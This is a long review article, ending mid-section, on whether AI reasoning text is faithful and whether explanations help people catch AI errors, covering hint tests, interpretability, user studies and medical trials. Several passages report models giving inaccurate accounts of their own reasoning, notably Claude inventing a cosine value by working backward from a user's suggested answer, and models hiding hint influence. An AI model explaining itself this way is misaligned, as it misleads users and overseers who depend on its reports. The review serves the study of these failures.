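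Barez and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that hint tests can make models look less faithful than they are. One possible reason is that an unsure model may change its answer after any change in wording, and would land on the hinted option by chance about one time in three. The test would then count its stated reasoning as unfaithful unless it mentioned an influence that didn't exist. Stated reasoning can also leave out the hint and still describe other considerations that affected the answer.

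A hint planted in a question is unusually easy for a model to mention, because it is a written sentence. A lender's chatbot that had learned to treat some neighbourhoods as risky would have no such sentence to mention. Researchers also find unfaithful explanations without planting hints. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model wrongly calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in a later step without comment. The 13 must have come from a calculation that the text doesn't describe.

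### How a model adds 36 and 59

The hint test compares a model's inputs with its outputs. Researchers can also look inside the network for patterns of activity that stand for particular ideas, and trace how those patterns affect one another. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes asking Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Claude first activated a pattern for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state to find the capital.

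The same method showed how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of calculations estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the model then combined the two. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, for instance, and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them. The school method is correct, so a reader who checked the explanation would find nothing wrong.

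Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three other models and also found a method unlike school arithmetic. These models represented numbers as points on a spiral. The researchers propose that the models add by rotating around it, much as a clock's hour hand moves from nine to two when it goes forward five hours.

Claude gave its explanation after it had answered, so the addition example shows more about justifications than about reasoning that a model writes before answering. If Claude had written "6 plus 9 is 15, carry the 1" first, those words might have affected the result.

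In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude did write out its working before the answer. The researchers asked it to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and suggested that the answer was 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. The researchers could see inside the network that Claude had got the 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5. On an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, they found that the model did the calculation it described.

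These examples are more direct evidence than the hint test, but there are few of them, and no chatbot user could check an answer this way. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's calculation, even on short prompts, and that people need a few hours to understand its findings for a prompt of a few dozen words.

### Which steps matter

Reasoning text can run to hundreds of sentences, and only some of them may affect the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each step. They cut off the text just before a step, had the model finish it 50 times and counted how often the model reached its original answer. Then they did the same with the step included.

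importance of a step = chance of the original answer just after the step − chance just before it

In one solution to a competition geometry problem, the model's reasoning included two checks for a mistake. They were worded very similarly, and the wording does not show which one affected the answer. The first check was of how the problem had been set up, and the model's chance of reaching its final answer did not change, so the check had an importance of 0. The later check was of the position of point A, which was wrong because of a sign error. The chance then rose from about 52% to about 94%, so this check had an importance of 0.42.

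Steps like the second check were rare. In one small model, only 1.8% of steps changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues asked other language models to find these steps by reading the text, and even the best scored far below the limit set by the precision of the measurements. Models trained for the task did better, but mainly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. They seldom found the steps that had led to a right one.

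A step can score zero for importance and still be necessary. Suppose a model always solves a certain problem, and always writes "3 × 60 = 180" along the way. Its chance of success is 100% before and after that line, so the line scores zero, even if the model could not have solved the problem without writing it. Du and colleagues accept this, and consider their measure most informative for problems that a model sometimes gets wrong.

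They also used the measure to test the effect of a hint. A small model read 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which most readers had blamed the writer, and judged whether the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its reasoning texts contained at least one important step. When given a hint that the writer was not to blame, the model agreed with it 95% of the time, and only 15% of its texts contained an important step. In most cases, the model had apparently settled on its answer because of the hint before writing any reasoning. A text can therefore mention a hint openly even though most of its steps had no effect on the answer.

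### Whether readers can tell

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can see how one sentence in a reasoning text affects another. They took texts that two models had written for simple maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new version meant something different, the deleted sentence had influenced the original.

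Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions about these texts. For each question, they saw a highlighted sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences would change it if deleted. They could also see how the changed sentence would begin. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Neither taking longer nor having experience with AI helped. The most popular choice was right on only 40% of the questions.

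In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is how many metres he runs in total. The highlighted sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice among the four options was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," even though another option restated the problem, including the 60 metres. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model began to plan what to find first and did not state the length of a sprint.

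A reader who chose the sentence that mentions 60 metres would have had a sensible idea of where the number came from. Deleting that sentence made no difference because the number was still in the question. The filler sentence affected what the model wrote next, but nobody would call it a reason to believe that each sprint is 60 metres.

Deletion can miss real reasons in the same way. Suppose a language model applies the hospital score to the 70-year-old patient with fast breathing. It writes that she gets 2 points for her age and 3 for her breathing, for a total of 5, so the hospital should refer her. If a researcher deletes the sentence about breathing, the model may read the chart again and still reach 5. The researcher would conclude that the sentence had no influence, yet the hospital would not have referred her if her breathing had been normal. To test whether her breathing was a reason,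 the researcher would have to change the chart.

The test also measured effects on the next sentence, which may not change the final answer. Both models could solve all the problems, so they might well have reached 540 metres with or without the filler. Levy and colleagues told participants exactly what to predict, so the poor scores are good evidence that people cannot foresee how a model uses its own text, but much weaker evidence that people misunderstand why it gave its answer.

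In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) identify the earlier steps that logically support each step of a model's reasoning, then try to measure how much the model relied on those steps and how much it relied on the rest of the text.

unfaithful share = reliance on steps that give no logical support ÷ total reliance on earlier steps

If a model's total reliance is 10 units and 3 of them come from steps that give no logical support, the unfaithful share is 30%. The sentence about breaking the problem down would add to this share even though it seems harmless, as would a hidden shortcut. Liu and colleagues found that models tended to be less certain of an answer when they relied more on unsupportive steps to reach it. The unfaithful share was not consistently related to whether the answer was right, so a correct answer does not indicate that the reasoning text is faithful.

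### When the model needs the text

Sprint problems are easy for these models, and reasoning text may matter more when a model could not reach the answer without it. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, mainly on Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model. They took questions the model had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning text, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue.

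| Questions | Model's usual accuracy | Ignored the error | Corrected it openly | Followed it to a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School maths | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The last column is the most reliable, because the split between ignoring and correcting an error depended heavily on the instructions Jia and Mu gave the language model that sorted the cases. Even so, 40.9% may be too high, since people who checked a sample reclassified some of the hard cases. The kind of error also differed: the school maths contained changed numbers or operations, while the other questions contained false statements. But when Jia and Mu put wrong numbers into harder arithmetic, the model being tested followed them 64.5% of the time.

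Du and colleagues found a similar pattern with their own measure. Solutions to difficult competition problems almost always had at least one important step, while many solutions to easier problems had none. The researchers also cite earlier work in which reasoning text tended to be faithful when a model needed that text to perform well.

This is the best evidence for taking reasoning text seriously, though a model that recovers from an error hasn't necessarily ignored its text. A person who finds a wrong figure in her notes may correct it and still find the notes useful. In a model specially trained to reason, planted errors led to wrong answers less often, and difficulty had less effect.

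A text can also determine the answer without being faithful. In the cosine example, Claude's answer of 4 followed from the 0.8 in its text, but the 0.8 had come from the answer the user suggested. Jia and Mu say their test covers only whether the text affects the answer, not whether it describes the calculation inside the network.

How difficult a question is depends on the model. A small model may have to write out a sum that a larger one can do without any text, so results from small models may not apply to the larger ones behind popular chatbots. If difficulty matters as much as these experiments suggest, a chatbot's reasoning text will be least informative on questions that are easy for it, such as the usual dose of a common drug. It may be more informative when the chatbot has to combine a patient's age, kidney function and five prescriptions.

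### What users get to see

Most of these experiments used the full reasoning text, but most chatbot users see only a summary or the answer. Young searched both the reasoning text and the final answer for words connected with the hint. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in 28.6% of the final answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Young thinks the models recognise a hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that the question asked them to select an option and they wrote a short answer. Searching for words is also a crude method, since a model can mention a professor without acknowledging that her opinion mattered. But someone who read only the answer would usually have seen no sign of a hint. Young did not test summaries.

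Developers can read the full text of a model's reasoning, and OpenAI researchers have argued that this text can be very useful for monitoring the model even when it is not completely faithful. A monitor can search thousands of these texts for signs of misbehaviour and be useful even if it catches only some cases, but a patient has one answer and wants to know what it was based on.

She can run part of the hint test herself. If she told the chatbot that her rash was probably shingles, she can start a new conversation, describe the rash in the same words and leave out her guess. A chatbot's answers may vary by chance, so she should do this several times with the guess and several times without. If the chatbot suggests shingles only when she does, her guess is probably affecting the answer, whatever reasons the chatbot gives.

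## Whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones

An inaccurate explanation of how an AI system reached its answer could still be useful if it helped people notice when the answer was wrong. To test whether explanations do this, researchers show people a mix of right and wrong AI answers, with or without explanations, and record which answers they accept.

The counts are easy to misread. In an invented example, an AI system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a user decides in each case whether to accept its answer.

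| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without explanations | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 14% |
| With explanations | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 18% |

Explanations made this user more trusting but worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without explanations, she accepted 75% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, a difference of 25 percentage points. With them, she accepted 90% and 80%, a difference of 10. The number of cases she judged correctly still rose from 70 to 76, because she accepted more answers and most of them were right. She would have scored 80 by accepting every answer.

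Palod and colleagues call the number in the last column false trust:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

This measure can also mislead. It falls when a user accepts more right answers, even if she accepts just as many wrong ones as before, and it depends on how often the system is wrong. It is safer to measure how often people accept right answers and wrong answers separately.

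### The earlier experiments

In a 2021 study, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices in New York with help from a model. Some participants saw the model's simple formula, and others saw only its estimates. Those who saw the formula were better at predicting the model's estimates, but no better at deciding when to follow them. They were also worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. An inaccurate explanation can't have caused these problems, because the formula they saw was the model itself.

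Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI help with logic questions and with judging whether reviews were positive. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared how confident three language models were in their answers with how confident readers were that the answers were right. Readers who saw the models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the models were. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

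Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response listed sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. But Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found that participants opened a source only 22–28% of the time, so many may have reacted to the links without reading the pages. The researchers had also chosen good sources, and as Kim and colleagues point out, broken links or worthless pages would presumably not help.

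### Hard exam questions

Palod and colleagues looked for people who could follow an explanation but probably not solve the problem themselves, because people who can solve it may ignore the explanation. They recruited high school graduates and gave them maths, physics and chemistry questions from JEE Advanced, a very difficult entrance exam for engineering colleges in India. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

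The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. The second also saw R1's full reasoning text, and the third saw a summary of it. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation, which argued that the answer was right, and the fifth saw a two-sided explanation, which argued both for and against it. Other models wrote the summaries and both types of explanation.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judging accuracy | False trust |
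| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

No group did well. Even the best two were only 60.4% accurate, and guessing would give 50%. Of these two, people who read the reasoning text accepted more of the right answers, while people who read both sides accepted fewer of the wrong ones.

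Palod and colleagues found that false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, yet they say that reasoning text and one-sided explanations increased it compared with the answer alone. They suggest that the answer-only group knew too little to judge the answers. That may be right, but every type of explanation still lowered false trust. Their claim fits the one-sided explanations best, because people who read them accepted a larger share of the wrong answers than the answer-only group did. People who read the reasoning text accepted about the same share of wrong answers as that group but many more right ones, so the text seems to have given them some useful information.

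The researchers also say that only two-sided explanations led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones. But in their figures, the summaries also did both, though the effect was smaller.

All these differences could be due to chance. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% is a difference of about seven answers. Even if two-sided explanations had no effect, groups of this size would differ by at least that much about three times in ten. That estimate treats every judgement as independent, but each person made several, so the true probability is probably higher.

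One example suggests why the two-sided explanations might not help much. The problem was to evaluate an integral, and R1's answer was right. The case for the answer worked through the calculation. The case against it listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting to halve a result, but did not show that R1 had made any of them. A reader who knew no calculus would struggle to tell this list from a real objection.

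Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes most often for the one-sided explanations (83%), even though a different model wrote these after R1 had answered. For R1's own reasoning text, the figure was only 56.5%.

People judged answers more accurately when they found the reasoning text unhelpful. They accepted 35.6% of those answers and judged 66.7% correctly, because most of the answers were wrong. When they found the text helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. A developer who rewrote the text to please readers might therefore remove a clue that was helping them spot wrong answers.

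Explanations seemed to help only people who did not already know the answer. Those who thought they might solve a problem with more time judged 47.4% of bare answers correctly and 64.0% of those with the two-sided explanation. Those who said they could not solve it improved less, from 46.7% with the bare answer to 58.9% with the reasoning text, their best result. Those who said they knew the answer did best with the bare answer, at 80.0%, and worst with the two-sided explanation, at 61.5%. Few people said they knew an answer, so this last comparison is very uncertain.

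### What readers miss

A person can accept a right answer for bad reasons, so it also helps to know whether readers notice faults in an explanation. For *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each read one AI judgement about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. The researchers gave each judgement either sound reasoning or reasoning with a planted fault, then asked each participant whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

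About two-thirds of readers reported an error when the reasoning contradicted itself (69.0%) or included an invented detail (66.3%). Only 39.4% did so when it left out an important step, and some of those were probably guessing, since 15.5% of readers reported an error in sound reasoning. Leaving out a step also hardly changed readers' agreement with the verdict, which was 4.00 out of 7, compared with 4.21 when the reasoning was sound. Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six models and found that omissions were the most common fault.

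The researchers also varied the tone, and confident wording such as "definitely" and "it is evident that" lowered readers' odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. If 60 readers in 100 would report an error in a neutral text, about 48 would report it in a confident one. The confident wording had no clear effect on how much people said they trusted the system, so a survey about trust would not have detected its influence.

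In everyday use, people probably notice fewer faults than this, because nobody asks them whether the reasoning contains an error. But a moral judgement has no agreed right answer, and some readers may have seen the gap and thought it unimportant.

Readers can also draw false conclusions about what an explanation leaves out. Xuan and colleagues found that this happened most with scores for each input and with pictures of how a model divides up the possible cases, and less with counterfactual explanations. For example, a borrower who reads that income had the highest score may conclude that a slightly higher income would have got her the loan, which doesn't follow from the score.

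Technical knowledge offers only limited protection against misplaced trust in explanations. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) showed people three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to deliver food. The robots made identical moves, but the first gave reasons for its moves in words, the second only described them, and the third displayed the numbers it used to choose them. These numbers were ratings of the possible moves, with no indication of why one was better. People with and without a background in AI put unwarranted faith in the numbers, and those with the background were more prone to it. The experiment measured people's impressions of the robots, so it can't show how many errors such faith would cause.

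### When checking is easier than solving

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether 8,633 is a prime number, and it says no, because 89 × 97 = 8,633. She might have to try dividing by two dozen primes to find this out herself, but she can check the explanation with one multiplication. If the explanation is wrong, the multiplication will show it, regardless of how the system found the two numbers.

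Suppose a user asks an AI system whether 8,629 is prime, and it correctly says yes. No short explanation would let her confirm this. The system could list every division it tried, but she would have to repeat them all or take its word. A longer explanation might make her more confident without making the answer any easier to check.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld used this idea in *In Search of Verifiability* to explain why so many experiments had disappointing results. They argued that an explanation improves people's decisions only if it helps them verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations don't. For instance, a list of the factors a system considered may be accurate but still leave a person to solve the whole problem herself. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2023 by having 731 people solve mazes with an AI system. Explanations reduced overreliance on the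 AI when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check.

A newer set of experiments fits this account. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 students ten logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI answered six questions correctly and four incorrectly. The table shows how often each group of 20 students accepted a right answer from the AI and how often they replaced a wrong one with the right one.

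| What people saw | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations helped with both right and wrong answers. A student who accepted every AI answer would have scored 60%, and only the group with AI explanations beat that. That group had only twenty people, but an improvement of 24 percentage points over seeing the answer alone is large. Even this group failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

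Cohen and colleagues got a different result with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a pattern. They tested a hundred students, again in groups of 20. The group with no AI help scored 24.6%, while the four groups that saw the AI's answers scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among those four. Students who also read a written explanation corrected only 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers.

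In another study with similar puzzles, 27 students first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, either text or a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

A student can compare a written argument with a written logic question line by line, but has to turn a description of shapes back into a picture before she can check it. Cohen and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the difference. But they also used a newer model for the logic questions, and its explanations may have been better, so their results do not establish why explanations helped with those questions.

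The exam experiment by Palod and colleagues also fits, since most participants lacked the knowledge to check the steps. On this account, an explanation can help as an argument even if it does not faithfully report how the system reached its answer.

### Evidence beside the explanation

For questions of fact, the evidence itself may be the easiest thing to check. Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as was used to build it. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the page, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

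One group saw only the system's verdict and a percentage for its certainty. A second group also read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of why the system was more or less certain. The groups used wrong verdicts 35.5%, 39.5% and 32.1% of the time, respectively, which were not significantly different. All three groups used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones.

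Nearly everyone looked at the evidence, and 64% of people opened both documents for every claim. That is a far larger share than clicked the links in Kim and colleagues' study, probably because the documents were on the same page. People without a written explanation opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups. Explanations may therefore save effort partly because people read them instead of the evidence, which could be dangerous if an explanation misstates the evidence.

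Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people evaluate the system, which is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment could not measure how people would have done without it. The researchers also hid where the documents came from and told participants to consider them reasonably reliable. Some participants guessed at reliability from the format, and one said that numbers from respectable sources usually persuaded them, although they could not see the sources. On the open web, a misleading document might be just as persuasive as the AI's explanation.

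Chenglei Si and colleagues tested a related question in 2024, also with fact-checking. People who read a language model's explanations relied on them too much when the explanations were wrong. Showing people arguments for and against each claim reduced this problem, but worked no better than showing them search results.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

One way to reduce overreliance is to make people give their own answer before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that this and similar designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so companies may be reluctant to use them.

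People who answer a question before seeing the AI's answer may cling to their own. In Cohen and colleagues' study, 27 students answered this way. When the AI disagreed, students switched to its answer 81.8% of the time if their confidence was at the lowest level, compared with 35.9% at the highest. Their accuracy after seeing the AI's answers was still only about 50%, even though the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists the rejection of good advice as a known risk of having people answer first, along with the extra effort.

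The AI can also state how uncertain it is. Steyvers and colleagues worded each explanation to match the model's confidence. Readers' estimates of accuracy then came closer to the truth for all three models, and readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

A model's confidence can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only to the extent that it is higher for the right ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, a 2026 paper, reviews how often this is the case on factual questions. Given one right answer and one wrong one, models are typically more confident in the right one about 70 to 85% of the time. In the paper's example, a model would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. Out of 100 answers, it could give at most about 37 of the 75 right ones, along with two wrong ones.

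Probabilities did not help in Cohen and colleagues' logic test, where the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. They looked more promising for the visual puzzles. The group that saw them scored 60.5%, and the researchers calculated from the existing answers that it could have scored 69.5% by taking the AI's answer when its first choice was well ahead of its second, and otherwise keeping the student's. This rule still needs to be tested on new people.

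Developers could also design reasoning text so that people can check it. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026), a model splits its solution to a maths problem into steps, each containing everything a reader needs to verify it. The reader can click on a step to see which earlier steps it depends on, and can correct a mistake where it occurs. Eighty people judged four solutions, two of them wrong, using either this version or ordinary reasoning text.

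People rated the new version as easier to use and more useful, but they judged 62% of solutions correctly with it, compared with 68% for those who read ordinary text. The difference was not statistically significant, so the new version may have made no difference or even helped a little. Each step was easier to check, but the text was about three times as long, and Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefits.

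In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues tested an evaluative AI tool, which gives evidence but no recommendation. People made more accurate decisions with it than with a recommendation or with an explanation alone, and they relied on the AI less. But they were slightly more likely to miss out on good advice than people who received a recommendation. This study is better evidence for showing both sides than the exam experiment, though the tool's evidence came from a statistical model. A language model that writes a case against every answer may not offer evidence of the same quality.

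All of these remedies have drawbacks, and a person who already checks carefully may not need them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for signs of overreliance in how people work. They planted plausible errors in a chatbot's replies and recorded 77 people using it to answer a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. Those who caught more errors tended to read the task carefully first and to edit what they pasted. Those who caught fewer tended to copy whole passages and keep returning to the chatbot's reply. Some of them had doubts and asked a follow-up question, but still accepted the false information.

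A program could detect these habits and intervene only when they appear. But the study only links the habits to overreliance; it doesn't show that changing them would help. Someone may copy a whole passage, for example, because she doesn't know enough to edit it. The program would also have to monitor everything a user clicks and types.

### What would settle the question

Most of these experiments are too small to detect the effects they look for. Suppose two-sided explanations reduce people's acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 46.9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need at least 730 judgements of wrong answers in each group. If each person judges four wrong answers, that means more than 180 people per group, about seven times as many as Palod and colleagues had.

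The AI in a study should also be wrong about as often as the systems people use. It was wrong 40% or 50% of the time in the recent experiments on exam questions, logic questions and fact-checking. This gives researchers plenty of errors to study, but it may also keep participants alert. People who see 19 right answers in a row may hardly read the explanation for the twentieth. A realistic test would need many more questions per person, preferably over several weeks, and should let some participants search the web as they would at home.

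The experiment could test the idea about checking directly with pairs of equally difficult questions, one with an easily verified reason and one without. The same model would write all the explanations, which would avoid the problem in Cohen and colleagues' comparison. Some participants would see only the answers, and others would see the answers with a statement of how often the AI is wrong. If ease of checking is what matters, explanations should help people reject wrong answers to the first kind of question but help little with the second. If explanations mainly persuade people, they should lead them to accept more wrong answers to both kinds.

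## Whether explanations help doctors catch AI errors

Doctors should be better able than most people to check an AI system's reasons, since a radiologist told that a scan shows fluid around the lungs can look for the fluid. But wrong advice misleads even experienced doctors, and there is little evidence so far that explanations prevent this.

### How far wrong advice pulls doctors

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy also fell, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

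*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) used a simulated AI, and 12 of its 40 suggestions were wrong. A system in routine use should make fewer mistakes, so the study shows how strongly a wrong suggestion influences radiologists but not how much harm wrong suggestions would do in a clinic. However, radiologists may be less alert when errors are rare.

Dratsch's figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so some of the gap probably reflects help from the right suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports another simulated study, which compared wrong advice with no advice. Wrong AI advice made the 223 health professionals in the study significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

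Doctors also make mistakes of their own, and some happen to match the AI's. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this occurs. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose conditions were deliberately hard to diagnose. In some consultations, the doctor saw possible diagnoses and brief reasons from a system made by Medsys AI, a company with ties to the research team. In the others, the system still made suggestions, but the doctor couldn't see them.

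When the system's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. On these figures, the advice accounts for only about 17 of the 55.8 percentage points, and that difference was not statistically significant. A study that reports only how often doctors agree with wrong advice can therefore greatly exaggerate the advice's influence. Overall, doctors included the right diagnosis among their three guesses 74.6% of the time with the system and 62.3% without it.

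### Heat maps and a deliberately biased system

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a flawed AI system's errors. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians, mostly doctors, written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

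The researchers asked each clinician to assess nine patients: two without AI, three with a normal AI model, three with a deliberately biased model, and one with a colleague's opinion instead of AI advice. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the models' ratings and 226 to see heat maps as well. For the biased models, the heat maps coloured parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

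Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Normal model | +2.9 |
| Normal model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did about 2.3 points better than those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The study therefore gives no good reason to rely on heat maps, though it can't rule out that they prevent well over half of the damage the biased model causes.

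The test made the bias easier to spot than it might be in practice, because the researchers had designed the bias and made sure that the heat map showed it. A real model that relied too much on age might still produce a map centred on the lungs. But most of these clinicians were not radiologists, and many had not known that AI models could be biased in this way, which made the bias harder for them to spot. Someone who does not suspect a bias may see a coloured patch in an odd place and assume that the computer has detected something she can't see.

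Heat maps have also added little when the AI was not deliberately biased. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. One study tested 35 readers in neurosurgery on 25 MRI scans. They were right on 82.5% of the scans by themselves, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps equals one extra correct scan for every five readers and was not statistically significant.

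The study *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* compared a heat map alone with a heat map plus the system's level of certainty. Its results are narrower than the title suggests, because the four radiologists who took part were no more accurate with the heat map alone. Adding the certainty level improved their accuracy by 2.8%, which suggests that it was more useful to them than the heat map.

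*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a larger gain. Three radiologists' accuracy on 912 images rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw heat maps. But they always read each image without the map first, so the second look alone might have improved their accuracy.

### Reasons that a dermatologist can check

A heat map shows a doctor where to look but not what to look for. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tested a system that names the visual features dermatologists use to tell a melanoma from a harmless mole, and marks where it found them. A dermatologist can then check whether each feature is in the marked area.

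Each of 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, first with only an AI system's diagnosis and later with its explanations too. Their average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The increase was statistically significant but amounted to less than half an image per dermatologist. Between the two rounds, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

The dermatologists saw the same images in both rounds, and always saw the explanations in the second. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors seldom remember medical images, but that evidence comes from radiology. The gain is small enough that practice with the task, or a change in how carefully the dermatologists worked, could also account for some of it.

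Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether the dermatologists caught more of the system's errors. In the eye-tracking part of the study, they disagreed with the system in 109 of 753 readings without explanations and 95 of 753 with them. Since there were only two possible diagnoses, a rise of about two percentage points in agreement and about three in accuracy would mean that most of the improvement came from accepting more right answers. This is a rough estimate, because the agreement and accuracy figures don't cover all the same readings.

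An earlier study by the same group found no significant gain from explanations. The system in that study showed every feature it had detected, including low-confidence ones, while the newer system showed only its highest-confidence explanation. The newer system was also more accurate, and its users had fewer other questions to answer. Any of these changes could explain the better result, but showing a doctor one well-supported reason is worth trying.

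### Reasoning text for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested the kind of explanation that a chatbot writes. In the study, 101 radiologists in the United States each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The cases came from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the radiologists had to type a diagnosis instead of picking one from a list.

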